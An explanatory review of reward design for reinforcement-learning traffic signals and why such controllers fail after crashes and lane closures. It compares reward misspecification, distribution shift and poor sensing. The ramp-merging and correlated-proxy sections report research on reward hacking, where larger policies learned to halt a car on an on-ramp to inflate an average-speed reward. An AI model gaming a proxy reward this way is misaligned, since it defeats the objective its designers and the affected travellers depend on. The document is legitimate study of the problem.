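# Why traffic-signal rewards such as minimising waiting time fail after accidents and road closures

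## How a traffic signal learns from a reward, and what an incident changes

Traffic signals divide green time at a junction among streams of traffic that cannot cross it together. Fixed-time signals, the oldest kind, repeat a plan that engineers drew up from past traffic counts. Actuated signals add detectors and a few rules that extend a green light while cars keep arriving and end it when no more come. Adaptive systems, the best known being SCATS and SCOOT, adjust their timings throughout the day using detector data. For about two decades, researchers have also been building signals that learn by trial and error, mostly in simulation. These use reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number, called the reward, after each decision and gradually changes its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time.

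The reward is usually a measure such as low total waiting time or short queues, and its designers have ordinary traffic in mind. An incident (here, any unplanned event that changes how a road works, such as a crash, a closure or a blocked lane) can cause a well-trained signal controller to make poor decisions. Researchers disagree about whether the reward is at fault or whether the problem is what the controller knows about the road or the conditions it trained in.

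### One junction

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained a controller on a simple four-way junction. In each direction, the main street has two through lanes and a left-turn lane, and the cross street has one through lane and a left-turn lane. At every decision the controller receives an observation, which here is a list of eighteen values: the number of vehicles in each of the ten approach lanes, and how many seconds each of the eight movements with its own signal has been green (zero if it is red).

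The controller then picks an action. Its choice is the next phase, meaning a set of movements that can safely have green together, and at this junction there are eight pairs to choose from. Minimum green times and the yellow and all-red intervals rule some of them out at any given moment, so the program removes those before the controller chooses. Traffic runs on until the next decision, and the controller receives its reward:

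$$r_t = -\sum_{v} \frac{d_{v,t}}{d_{\max}}$$

Here $d_{v,t}$ is the delay of vehicle $v$, the extra time it has taken compared with an empty road, and $d_{\max}$ is a constant, 300 seconds. Forty cars with thirty seconds of delay each give a reward of −4. The minus sign makes the reward higher when delay is lower.

A single reward is a bad guide to a good decision, because clearing one queue now may push a wave of cars into another queue a minute later. What the controller learns to maximise is the return, which Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods*, write as

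$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, r_{t+i}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Kwesiga and colleagues use 0.99, so a reward a hundred decisions away still counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy. In this controller it is a neural network that turns the eighteen numbers into a probability for each phase. A second network supplies the value estimate, a prediction of the return still to come. After each decision the training program compares prediction with outcome:

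$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the value estimate before the decision and $V(s_{t+1})$ the one after it. If $A_t$ is positive, the result was better than predicted, and training makes that choice more likely in similar conditions; if it is negative, training makes the choice less likely. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also limits how much the policy can change in one update. Other controllers have no separate policy network and instead estimate a return $Q(s,a)$ for every available action, then take the one with the highest estimate.

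In both designs, the value estimate summarises past experience, so it reflects how many cars usually leave on a green and where they usually go, even though nobody specified these facts.

Nearly all of that experience comes from simulators, since training takes thousands of practice runs. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) reports that the most popular simulator in this field is SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility). SUMO is an open-source program that models each vehicle's acceleration, braking and lane changes individually.

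### The usual rewards

Delay is one choice among several.

| Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Waiting time | Time that vehicles on the approaches have spent standing, with a minus sign |
| Queue length | Number of standing vehicles on all approach lanes, with a minus sign |
| Change in delay | Total delay of the vehicles present at the last decision, minus the total now |
| Speed | Average speed of the vehicles on the network |
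| Throughput | Vehicles that clear the junction, or leave the network, after the last action |
| Pressure | Imbalance between vehicles on the lanes entering and leaving the junction, with a minus sign |

Chen and colleagues cite a review of 26 years of research in which 30% of papers based the reward on queue lengths, 13% on delay, 9% on waiting time and 4% on throughput. The pattern is similar among the seven learned controllers in *LibSignal*, a shared software library by Mei, Lei and colleagues (2022). Four base the reward on the number of waiting vehicles, two on pressure and one on waiting time. Many other designs use a weighted sum of several measures. Wei and colleagues object that nobody has a principled way to set the weights, and that small changes in them can produce very different results.

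Designers define waiting time in different ways. Some measure it from when a vehicle enters the network. Others measure it from when the vehicle last moved, so a car's waiting time resets to zero if it creeps forward one length.

All of these are proxy rewards, measurable stand-ins for the intended objective. The intended objective is what the people responsible for the road want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Researchers mostly take it to be a short travel time over the whole trip. Travel time is a poor reward in practice because it can't be measured until the trip ends, and by then the driver has passed several junctions where controllers have each made many decisions. Working out how much each decision affected the total is close to impossible. The controller also usually has no information about the driver's destination, and travel time depends partly on things that no signal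 controls, such as how fast people can drive when the road is empty.

For a single junction, though, the proxy can be exact. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, proved that minimising the average queue also minimises average travel time, and the proof is a piece of double counting. Take $N$ vehicles that all arrive and get through within $\tau$ seconds. Each second, count how many are standing; that is the queue. Add up the counts and the sum is the total number of seconds that all the drivers spent waiting. Average travel time is therefore

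$$\bar{T} = \frac{\tau\,\bar{q}}{N} + \frac{l}{\mu}$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average queue, $l$ the length of the road and $\mu$ the speed of an unobstructed car. Only the first term depends on the signal.

The result holds only if rewards are undiscounted ($\gamma = 1$), the set of vehicles is fixed, the whole queue is counted, and every vehicle gets through. It also covers only one junction, not its neighbours. A crash can violate all of these conditions except the discounting.

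### Saturation flow and max-pressure control

Saturation flow is the rate at which a queue discharges on green. If drivers cross the stop line two seconds apart, it is 3,600 ÷ 2 = 1,800 vehicles an hour per lane, a common figure in practice. It puts a floor under the green time that each lane needs, which Zheng and colleagues state as

$$\frac{g_j}{C} \ge \frac{f_j}{s_j}$$

with $g_j$ the green time for lane $j$, $C$ the length of the signal cycle, $f_j$ the rate of arrivals and $s_j$ the saturation flow. A lane with 600 arrivals an hour and a saturation flow of 1,800 needs green for at least a third of the cycle. With less, its queue grows without limit.

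Saturation flow also appears in max-pressure control, a fixed rule that involves no learning and that researchers often use as the standard to beat. Pravin Varaiya published it in 2013. For each phase $p$ the controller computes

$$P(p) = \sum_{(i \to o)\,\in\,p} s_{io}\,(q_i - q_o)$$

and gives green to the phase with the largest result. The sum runs over the movements in the phase; $q_i$ is the queue waiting to make the movement, $q_o$ the queue on the road it leads into, and $s_{io}$ the movement's saturation flow. Wei and colleagues give a simpler version without $s_{io}$, which picks the same phase so long as every movement discharges at the same rate.

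Suppose twelve cars are waiting to go north, onto a road where two are queuing, and fifteen are waiting to go east, onto a road where nine are queuing. If both directions discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour, the northbound pressure is 18,000 and the eastbound pressure is 10,800. North gets the green, even though fewer cars are waiting, because the queue on the road ahead is much shorter. If a crash then halves the northbound discharge rate, the northbound pressure drops to 9,000 and the green should go east. The controller will only make that change if a person or an estimator has updated its northbound rate from 1,800 to 900.

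### What a blocked lane alters

The standard mathematical framework for these controllers is the Markov decision process. According to Chen and colleagues, it assumes that the controller observes the complete state of the junction, that a given action in a given state always has the same odds of leading to each next state, and that rewards add up. A blocked lane undermines the first two assumptions.

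An incident first lowers the discharge rate. For example, a westbound approach might have two lanes and 900 arrivals an hour, and cross a street that needs 55% of the cycle. With both lanes open, the approach discharges 3,600 vehicles per hour of green, so it needs 25% of the cycle and the junction can serve both roads. If a crash at the stop line shuts one lane, westbound traffic needs 50%, the total rises to 105%, and no division of the green can clear both roads. Yellow and all-red time, which takes three to six seconds at each change, increases the shortfall. The signal can then only control which queue grows, which is a different problem from the one it was trained on and arguably a political one.

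If the cross street keeps its 55%, the westbound queue grows by 90 vehicles an hour. At seven metres per car in two lanes, 90 cars take up 315 metres. Where junctions are 300 metres apart, the queue therefore reaches the upstream junction within the hour and blocks it, which is called spillback. Drivers there who are heading into the full road then cannot move, even on a green light.

Drivers meanwhile change their routes. Some turn off early, others hear about the crash and avoid the area, and side streets with short greens fill up. Changes in where people are going can make a learned controller perform worse even when every lane is open. Kwesiga and colleagues found that a controller trained on one pattern of origins and destinations did well on similar patterns but worse on very different ones, while a controller trained on many patterns outperformed actuated control even on demand quite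 unlike its training. Their tests varied the demand but not the road, so the results apply to rerouting but not to the lost lane.

Sensors also limit what the controller can detect. Many junctions rely on wire loops under the road surface, which, as Wei and colleagues note, register a vehicle only as it passes. They therefore produce a count of zero both for an empty lane and for one in which traffic cannot move. Cameras do better within their detection zone, but they cannot distinguish a queue that just reaches the edge of the zone from one that runs far beyond it. Sensing this coarse is normal in some places. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) presents a controller designed for a junction in Kuwait. It uses aggregate counts from fixed roadside sensors because those are the data that the authorities there have.

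More detailed data would not always help. The eighteen numbers in Kwesiga and colleagues' design include an exact count for every lane, but none of them shows whether a lane is closed, so fifteen cars waiting at a red light produce the same observation as fifteen cars stuck behind a wreck.

Only the reward formula stays the same after an incident. It still adds up the delays and divides by 300 seconds. But once a controller has finished training and runs with a fixed policy, it no longer needs the reward, which shaped that policy months before the crash.

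### Three possible faults

If a controller behaves badly at the half-closed junction, its reward might be measuring the wrong thing. When the aim is to cut total waiting, a second of green is worth most wherever the most cars can leave per second, so a very good optimiser may starve the damaged approach of green and leave the people behind the crash waiting. Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward and the intended objective that leads a good optimiser to unwanted behaviour. Its distinguishing sign is that more skill does not help, so the controller still starves the approach even with perfect information and unlimited practice on the closed road.

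In other cases, the reward may be sound but the policy or traffic model wrong for the changed road. The value estimate is still based on a westbound green releasing two lanes of traffic, or the max-pressure formula still uses the old figure of 1,800. Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a controller was trained in and those it meets in use. Training the controller with roads closed, or correcting the figure, should fix it.

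Finally, the sensors may not show the incident. If traffic stopped by a red light and traffic stopped by a wreck produce the same inputs, a policy that acts only on the current observation must respond to both in the same way, regardless of its training or reward. Fixing this requires a better sensor, a message from the control room, or at least some memory of how traffic moved during the last few green lights.

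The faults can occur together and can look alike from the roadside. For example, if a controller keeps learning in the field, a short detection zone truncates the queue in both its observation and its reward.

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) have come closest to separating these faults by experiment. They trained controllers in one simulated environment and ran them in a second that differed in only one respect: the controller's observations, the effect of its actions, the traffic dynamics or the objective. Observations, traffic dynamics and objective correspond roughly to the three faults above. The action tests covered delayed signal changes and forbidden switches, which have more to do with signal hardware. Performance fell in all four cases. Delayed signal changes caused the largest loss but were among the easiest problems to fix, so the size of a loss did not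 indicate how hard it was to repair.

In the reward tests, the controller trained on its usual reward, and the experimenters then scored it on a hidden objective that gave weight to things like emissions, safety or fairness. Of three remedies, only the one that estimated the hidden weights from results improved on doing nothing. It had some advantage because it kept the original policy as a fallback and so could not end up worse. Al Rafi and colleagues leave lane closures to a future version of the benchmark. Their results show that the faults are separable in principle, but do not show which one dominates after a crash.

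### How much learned control is in use

Signal controllers based on reinforcement learning have seen very little use on real streets. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, no city had ever deployed one, but they had missed at least one deployment, in Greater Manchester. The British sensor company VivaCity dates the first live use of its system there to early 2020, and by that September the system controlled three neighbouring junctions in Salford. VivaCity later extended it to a whole corridor on the Manchester–Salford border and left it running for long periods without constant human monitoring. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local digital infrastructure programme, quotes the company's chief executive as saying that in a Cambridge pilot, journey times for motor traffic were similar to those under a recalibrated version of MOVA, an established British control system.

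Recent papers still describe learned signal control as largely undeployed. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, call field use rare and say that working systems depend on hand-written rules and a good deal of human oversight, for incidents as well as routine traffic. One exception is their own controller, a small language model trained partly by reinforcement learning. It runs ten junctions, used by over 55,000 drivers a day, in an unnamed Chinese city. In a six-week comparison with manual control, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3. Kwesiga and colleagues (March 2026) treat actuated control as the prevailing practice and list several problems to solve before learned control is ready for the field. Alsaqabi reports that fixed-time and actuated signals still dominate in Kuwait.

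News about "AI traffic lights" can exaggerate how widely signals learn from rewards, because the label covers systems that work quite differently. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller that has run one busy junction since August 2025. It simulates the traffic at the junction up to ten times a second and picks the best of the permitted signal plans, so it needs no policy learned from a reward. The department's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) describes a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning, but in simulated traffic.

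There is even less evidence about incidents. One research team trained signals specifically to help a road network recover from disruption, allowing for drivers changing their routes, but its results also come from simulation. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption*, the controller would need to be calibrated with local detector and incident data, checked against signal-safety rules, and tested under real disturbances with human oversight before it was used on a street.

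## The view that waiting time is the wrong objective during an incident

Some researchers attribute these failures to the reward itself. Ghanadbashi (2024) argues in a doctoral thesis, *Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments*, that a reward for reducing waiting times may not capture the impact of a sudden accident or road closure, and so may not guide the controller to a sensible response. The thesis also describes a signal whose goals, based on past traffic patterns, no longer fit after an accident closes roads and diverts traffic. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *LLM-Assisted Light* that learned signals usually rely on rewards that may miss rare but critical events, such as the arrival of an emergency vehicle or an unexpected blockage.

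Both works make the argument in a few sentences, to justify building something else. Ghanadbashi's controller revises its goals during the event, and Wang and colleagues use a language model to make the decision. Ghanadbashi's thesis also conflates this problem with another, that the controller may never have been trained for such events. That second problem is distribution shift, which more training might fix, whereas a flaw in the reward would remain after any amount of training, as two small examples show.

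### An ambulance and a full street

Suppose twelve cars are waiting on the main road and one ambulance on the side street, and each approach needs 20 seconds of green to clear. Whichever approach goes second waits an extra 20 seconds. Sending the ambulance first adds 12 × 20 = 240 vehicle-seconds of waiting, while sending the cars first adds only 20. A controller that minimises total waiting time therefore serves the ambulance last. This holds even if the controller can identify the ambulance, because the reward counts its waiting time the same as any car's.

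The exact definition of waiting time makes some difference. In some designs, every vehicle adds its whole accumulated wait to the penalty at each step, so long waits cost disproportionately more. If the steps are one second apart, keeping a vehicle that has already waited $W$ seconds for another 20 costs roughly

$$\int_W^{W+20} w\,dw = 20W + 200$$

Twelve newly arrived cars would incur a penalty of 12 × 200 = 2,400, so the ambulance gets its green once $W$ passes 110 seconds. This is better than never getting one, but the ambulance still waits nearly two minutes at one junction.

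Counting people instead of vehicles doesn't help much either. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) describes a reward based on the number of travellers delayed, whether they are in cars, on public transport or on foot. That reward would favour a full bus, but it would still give twelve drivers priority over an ambulance carrying a crew of two and a patient.

The obvious fix is to give the ambulance a weight in the reward. Any weight above 12 works in this example, and a longer queue needs a higher one. A designer could choose 1,000. Ambulances are foreseeable, so this particular omission is easy to correct once somebody notices it.

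A tow truck on its way to the crash is a more awkward case for this view. Every minute it spends at a red light keeps the lane shut for another minute and delays everybody behind the crash. A controller that minimised waiting across the whole network, and had information about the truck's purpose, would send it through first without any special weight. Total waiting time is a good objective here, but the controller lacks that information. So only some of the vehicles that deserve priority after a crash are evidence against the reward.

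In the second example, a crash has shut the far end of a single-lane street 140 metres long. The street holds twenty cars at seven metres per car, and ten are already standing in it. Ten more cars are waiting to enter from the junction at the near end, where another six are waiting to cross towards an open road. Twenty seconds of green will clear either queue. The junction's reward counts waiting only on its own approaches, so a green light cuts the count by 200 vehicle-seconds if it goes to the ten cars and by 120 if it goes to the six. The controller therefore releases the ten, which drive a short distance, fill the street and stop again.

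The ten drivers have saved no time, while the six could have been on their way. The street is now full, so the next car to enter may stop in the middle of the junction and block the cross traffic too. A controller that plans ahead might hold that car back, because a blocked junction adds to its own count later. It has no such reason to hold back the ten cars, because they leave its count for good once they enter the street.

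Other rewards account for the street ahead. Pressure, the measure behind max-pressure control, subtracts the downstream queue from the upstream one. The blocked direction scores 10 − 10 = 0 and the open one 6 − 0 = 6, so the six cars get the green light. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025) gives each junction a local reward designed to discourage spillback and adds a regional term. *Reinforcement Learning Traffic Optimization for Smart Cities* (2025) compares waiting time, queue length and an equal mixture of the two as rewards, including at two closely spaced junctions. The mixture kept the queue between those junctions within the available space. Traffic there was moderate to heavy but the road was intact, so the result shows only that a better reward can prevent ordinary spillback.

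### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort flawed rewards into three kinds and use road traffic to explain them.

- **Misweighting:** the reward has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions. A city might care about both commute times and hard acceleration, which raises emissions, and give acceleration too little weight.
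- **Ontological misspecification:** the reward uses a different measure for the same idea, such as high average speed in place of short commutes.
- **Scope:** the reward covers too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, its signals may push the congestion onto local streets.

The full street is an error of scope. Waiting time is reasonable to measure there, but the junction measures it only up to the stop line. The ambulance is an error of weighting if the objective is waiting time with some people's seconds counting more than others'. It could equally be an error of concept, since the city wants the patient to live and waiting time doesn't measure that. The distinction matters in practice because a designer can tune a weight, but has to think of a missing concept before adding it.

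Waiting time is more clearly the wrong objective when it is defined to reset whenever a car moves. On an ordinary day few cars creep forward for long, so time spent standing still is a fair measure of delay. After a crash, a whole queue may creep past the scene one car length at a time, so its recorded waiting time stays low even if the drivers are delayed by half an hour.

Al Rafi and colleagues put the gap between reward and objective into an equation. In their benchmark, the real objective has the form

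$$R_{\text{real}} = \sum_i w_i\, r_i + \sum_j \alpha_j\, g_j$$

The $r_i$ are familiar components such as queue length, and their real weights $w_i$ may differ from those used in training. The $g_j$, with weights $\alpha_j$, are terms that appear only in the real objective. The ambulance could be represented by a larger weight on a vehicle the reward already counts, or by a term missing from the training reward. Missing terms are harder to handle. One remedy that was tested trains controllers on a range of weights and keeps the one that does best in the real setting, but it can only combine components that the simulator can compute.

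Al Rafi and colleagues also trained a reference controller directly on the true objective. If that controller also performs badly, something other than the reward makes the problem hard. Running the same check on a road with a lane closed would show how much of the poor performance is due to the reward.

### A car held on the ramp

Pan and colleagues also tested what happens when a learner becomes very good at maximising a flawed reward. In one simulation, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving. A learned policy controls the acceleration of the few automated cars, using their positions and speeds and those of the cars just ahead and behind. The policy is meant to keep the average commute short, but it is rewarded for average speed.

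Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp and left them there, which can increase a reward based on average speed. In a hypothetical case, eleven cars average 27 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car stays stopped on the ramp while the other ten drive at 30, the average rises to 300 ÷ 11, or about 27.3, even though one car never arrives.

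The switch from merging to blocking came abruptly as the neural networks grew. At a certain size, performance on the true objective dropped sharply, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They tested nine flawed rewards in four simulations: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of the nine made the true outcome worse as the learner improved, and four of them did so abruptly, three in traffic. One flawed traffic reward, which penalised acceleration too little, did no harm. A gap between reward and objective therefore predicts bad behaviour only when the learner can get more reward by exploiting it.

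Two of their other results suggest that better equipment may not make up for a poor reward. Finer control over the cars' acceleration left the reward about the same and made the true outcome worse. In the pandemic simulation, where the reward left out the political cost of restrictions, more testing gave the policy more accurate information about infections, but its true performance fell slightly. If the same holds for signals, a city that installs better cameras without changing a flawed reward could make a junction perform slightly worse. This is only an analogy, because the traffic policy drove cars on an open highway and did not control signals.

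### When the event breaks the link

A later paper gives this kind of failure a formal definition. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose a proxy in the first place. They picture ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that goes along with the objective under that behaviour. Call the ordinary behaviour the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the true reward $R$ and the proxy $\tilde{R}$. The proxy is reasonable if the two are positively correlated over the situations and actions that the base policy produces:

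$$\operatorname{corr}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(\tilde{R},\, R\right) = r > 0$$

Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ that optimises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted return, scaled by a constant.

The ramp example fits the definition. Under human-like driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, because people hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently. Optimising for speed led to a rare situation in which that relationship fails. Laidlaw and colleagues scored driving by the negative of total commute time, so scores closer to zero are better. Human-like driving scored −2,280, and the policy trained only on speed scored −57,380. They then penalised the policy for reaching situations and taking actions that were unlikely under human-like driving. With the best setting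 of that penalty, the policy scored −1,150, which was better than human-like driving even though its speed reward was still flawed.

In the ramp experiment, the road stays the same and optimisation leads to unusual situations in which waiting time no longer reflects trip time. After a crash, the road itself changes, while the controller may be behaving exactly as it did the day before. Before the crash, a car that cleared the junction got home sooner, so low waiting at the junction was a good sign for the whole trip. With the street ahead shut, clearing the junction no longer gets the driver home sooner. This can happen without any optimisation, since a fixed-time signal with no reward will send cars into the same full street.

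This limits how much the ramp remedy could help during an incident. Keeping a controller close to a trusted policy helps when that policy is still good, but here the policy's track record comes from an open road. The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues prove compares two policies in the same environment, so it does not cover a road that has since lost a lane. The two failures can also combine. A controller that keeps learning after the crash might learn that releasing cars into the blocked street increases its reward, and do it more often.

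The ambulance example fits neither pattern well. The reward weighted ambulances wrongly from the start, but the mistake went unnoticed on ordinary days because ambulances are rare, and it becomes apparent only when a crash brings them in.

### Comparisons in ordinary traffic

One early result from the many comparisons of signal rewards seems to count heavily against waiting time. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) simulated a junction in Greater Manchester and calibrated the simulation with three and a half months of sensor data. For each reward they trained ten controllers, kept the best, and scored it by how long the average vehicle stood still. The controllers rewarded for speed kept drivers waiting less than those rewarded for low waiting time.

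Two later studies examined the same question on different road networks. *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Koohy, Stein and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper, simulated part of Ingolstadt in Germany with an independent controller at each junction. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) used a single invented junction. The table gives the average waiting time in seconds under three training rewards and under a conventional controller.

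| Study | Waiting-time reward | Speed reward | Queue reward | Conventional control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabrejas Egea and colleagues, high demand | 26.3 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 27.9 (actuated) |
| Koohy and colleagues, normal demand | 33.6 | 1,282.1 | 66.6 | 163.0 (MOVA) |
| Mundane and colleagues | 320.1 | 16.7 | 9.3 | 323.6 (max-pressure) |

In Manchester the gap was small in light traffic (6.6 seconds against 6.2) and widened at 2,400 vehicles an hour, slightly more than the junction could serve. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that speed is measured at a single moment, while waiting time carries over from earlier decisions and so fits the Markov framework less well. The second is that a reward based on stopped time does not penalise crawling cars. The discount factor may also have contributed. They set it at 0.8, and their controller could make a decision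 every 0.6 seconds, so a reward ten decisions away counted for only about 11% as much as an immediate one.

In Ingolstadt the ranking of the rewards reversed, and the speed reward performed very badly. Koohy and colleagues suspect that a controller in a network can't separate delays caused by its own actions from those caused by the signal upstream. When they increased traffic by half, the best reward was one that multiplied the longest individual wait by the length of the queue. The average wait was 118 seconds, compared with 186 under the plain waiting-time reward. They think that including the longest wait protects drivers who cross the main flow, who tend to be left waiting when the reward counts only queues. *DeCoR* (2026) builds on the same measure and adds steep penalties for extreme waits, to stop a policy from improving average flow by making a few people wait far longer.

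The 2026 study's results agree with Manchester's on how rewarding speed compares with rewarding waiting time, but differ elsewhere. Its lowest waiting time, 4.4 seconds, came from rewarding the *change* in waiting time since the last decision. In Manchester that reward was among the worst, at 29.2 seconds. These differences make it hard to rank the rewards in general.

In the figures from Mundane and colleagues, the controller with the waiting-time reward had the shortest average travel time, 22.6 seconds, even though it got only 381 vehicles through, compared with 664 for the speed reward. This is probably because the average covers only completed trips. Koohy and colleagues warn about this problem in SUMO, which leaves unfinished journeys out of its output, so a controller can look good by stranding people. This is a concern when evaluating signals on a closed road, where stranded drivers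 matter most.

None of this makes waiting time the wrong objective. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues found that it was a poor training signal at their junction, but they still scored every controller on it. *OracleTSC* (2026) reports a similar problem with queue length. It judges queue length to be well aligned with efficient traffic in the long run, but finds that changes in arrivals can swamp the effect of any single decision on the reward. When the experimenters used that reward to train a small language model to run a junction, the model either collapsed or barely improved under every training setting they tried.

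Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, treat the choice of a signal's reward as an alignment problem, that of getting a system to pursue what its users want. Their objective was low carbon dioxide emissions, but training was inefficient when they rewarded this directly. Rewards that combined queue length and braking reduced emissions with some weightings but failed with others.

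The best evidence for the view that the reward is at fault comes from pedestrian waiting times. In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) tested thirty rewards at a Manchester junction with crossings. With a reward that gave equal weight to vehicle delay and pedestrian waiting, drivers in normal traffic waited 6.4 seconds on average and pedestrians waited 850 seconds, because the controller rarely if ever gave pedestrians a green. Putting 95% of the weight on pedestrians cut their wait to 26 seconds and raised the drivers' to 7.9.

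Weights that looked tolerable in normal traffic could also fail when the road filled up. With 80% of the weight on pedestrians, their average wait under the delay reward was 47 seconds in normal traffic, 79 at peak and 143 when demand exceeded capacity. Another version divided the penalty by an estimate of demand and gave pedestrians 95% of the weight, and their wait rose from 49 seconds to 425. Since a crash can saturate a junction at an otherwise quiet hour, weights tuned on normal days may be furthest off after one. But a reward that combined vehicle speed, scaled by demand, with a capped term for pedestrian waiting kept pedestrians' average wait at about 15 seconds at all three levels of demand, with no weights to tune.

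All of these comparisons ran on open roads, as did the most recent work. Alsaqabi trained controllers with the waiting-time term, the queue term or both removed from the reward, and tested them with demand up to 15% above or below normal, but the study did not cover incidents.

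## The view that the objective is sound and the controller's picture of the road is wrong

A signal with a sensible objective can still make poor decisions if its information about the road is out of date. Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, take this view of conventional adaptive signals. Engineers set figures such as each lane's saturation flow in advance, from experience, and those figures stay the same when a crash cuts a lane's capacity. A controller that relies on them then predicts traffic wrongly and chooses badly. On this view, the remedy is to correct the figures and keep the objective.

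### Green for cars that cannot move

The problem is easiest to see in max-pressure control, which multiplies the difference between upstream and downstream queues by the saturation flow. Suppose a crash at the stop line has shut a single-lane approach where 40 cars are waiting, while 15 cars are waiting on the cross street. Both exits are empty, and both movements have a weight of 1,800 vehicles an hour. The pressures are

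$$40 \times 1{,}800 = 72{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 15 \times 1{,}800 = 27{,}000$$

so the blocked approach gets the green and nobody moves.

If ten more cars a minute arrive on each approach, the queues are 90 and 65 cars long after five minutes. The difference is still 25 cars, and the controller still gives the green to the wrong approach.

A maximum green time forces a switch, but the cross street's queue may still grow. With a maximum of 45 seconds, a minimum of 15 and three seconds of yellow at each change, the controller gives the blocked approach 45 seconds of green and the cross street 15, then repeats. Each cycle takes 66 seconds, in which 11 cars arrive on the cross street and only seven or eight get through.

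Without a maximum green, the controller's behaviour eventually depends on the length of the blocked street. If that street holds 60 cars, its queue stops growing after two minutes, and the cross street's queue overtakes it after four and a half minutes. From then on, the controller gives the cross street just enough green to keep its queue at about 60 cars.

Setting the blocked road's weight to zero solves the problem by immediately giving the cross street the green. Cars then leave the cross street at 30 a minute while 10 a minute arrive, so its queue of 15 clears in 15 ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.75 minutes, or 45 seconds.

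A jam beyond the junction can cause a similar error. Max-pressure usually copes with such a jam, because a queue on the exit road lowers the pressure. But *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows a case from its own simulation where the method fails. The first driver in a left-turn queue wants the leftmost lane of the next street, which is jammed, and holds up everybody behind. The formula averages the queues on that street, weighting each lane by the share of drivers who usually head for it, so the empty lanes lower the average. With 15 cars waiting to turn, 20 in the jammed lane and a usual share of 30%, the waiting queue minus the average is 15 − 0.3 × 20 = 9, and the left turn may still get a green light. If the controller used the current share, and every waiting driver wanted the jammed lane, the result would be 15 − 20 =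 −5.

Max-pressure theory has from the start included a way for the controller to correct its traffic figures. As Al Asif and colleagues recount, Varaiya's 2013 paper included an adaptive version that estimates saturation flows and turning shares, and proved that queues stay bounded if the estimates converge to the true values. *Enlarging Stability Region of Urban Networks with Imminent Supply Prediction* (Lin and Li, 2023) proved that a network can serve more traffic when the controller knows the current discharge rates more accurately.

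Suppose a junction has two approaches that always have queues, and in each short interval each approach can independently discharge either two cars or none, with equal odds. A controller with only the average rates gets an average of one car through per interval, whichever approach it picks. A controller with the current rates gets two cars through unless both approaches are stuck, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 1.5. Lin and Li had everyday causes in mind, such as heavy vehicles, parking and pedestrians, but a crash also changes the discharge rate, and by more.

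*Position weighted backpressure intersection control for urban networks* (2018) describes simulations of a road network with one or two lanes blocked for an hour or two. When two of three lanes were blocked, the network failed to recover under standard max-pressure control (also called backpressure), a variant that allows for the storage space on each road, or fixed timing. Fixed timing uses no reward, so a faulty reward cannot be the whole explanation, although the network might not recover from such a large loss of capacity under any signal control.

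### Why the blocked cars' waiting cancels out

In the standard queueing model, the number of cars that leave an approach in one time step is

$$\min(C \cdot S,\; x)$$

where $C$ is the number that could leave on green, $S$ is 1 for green and 0 for red, and $x$ is the queue. With the road shut, $C$ is zero, so no cars leave on either signal. The total waiting that follows from a signal choice $a$ is then

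$$W(a) = W_{\text{blocked}} + W_{\text{cross}}(a)$$

The first term does not depend on $a$, so it drops out when the controller compares two choices. Over the next 45 seconds, the example gives these totals in vehicle-seconds, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Green goes to | Waiting on blocked approach | Waiting on cross street | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked approach | 1,970 | 840 | 2,810 |
| Cross street | 1,970 | 340 | 2,310 |

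A controller that minimised waiting time and had the closure in its traffic model would therefore serve the cross street without needing a special term in the reward for blocked cars.

This counts against blaming the reward. When a reward is misspecified, a good optimiser scores well on it while the outcome gets worse. Here the controller scores badly on waiting time itself, by about 500 vehicle-seconds in 45 seconds, so low waiting time cannot have led it to the wrong choice.

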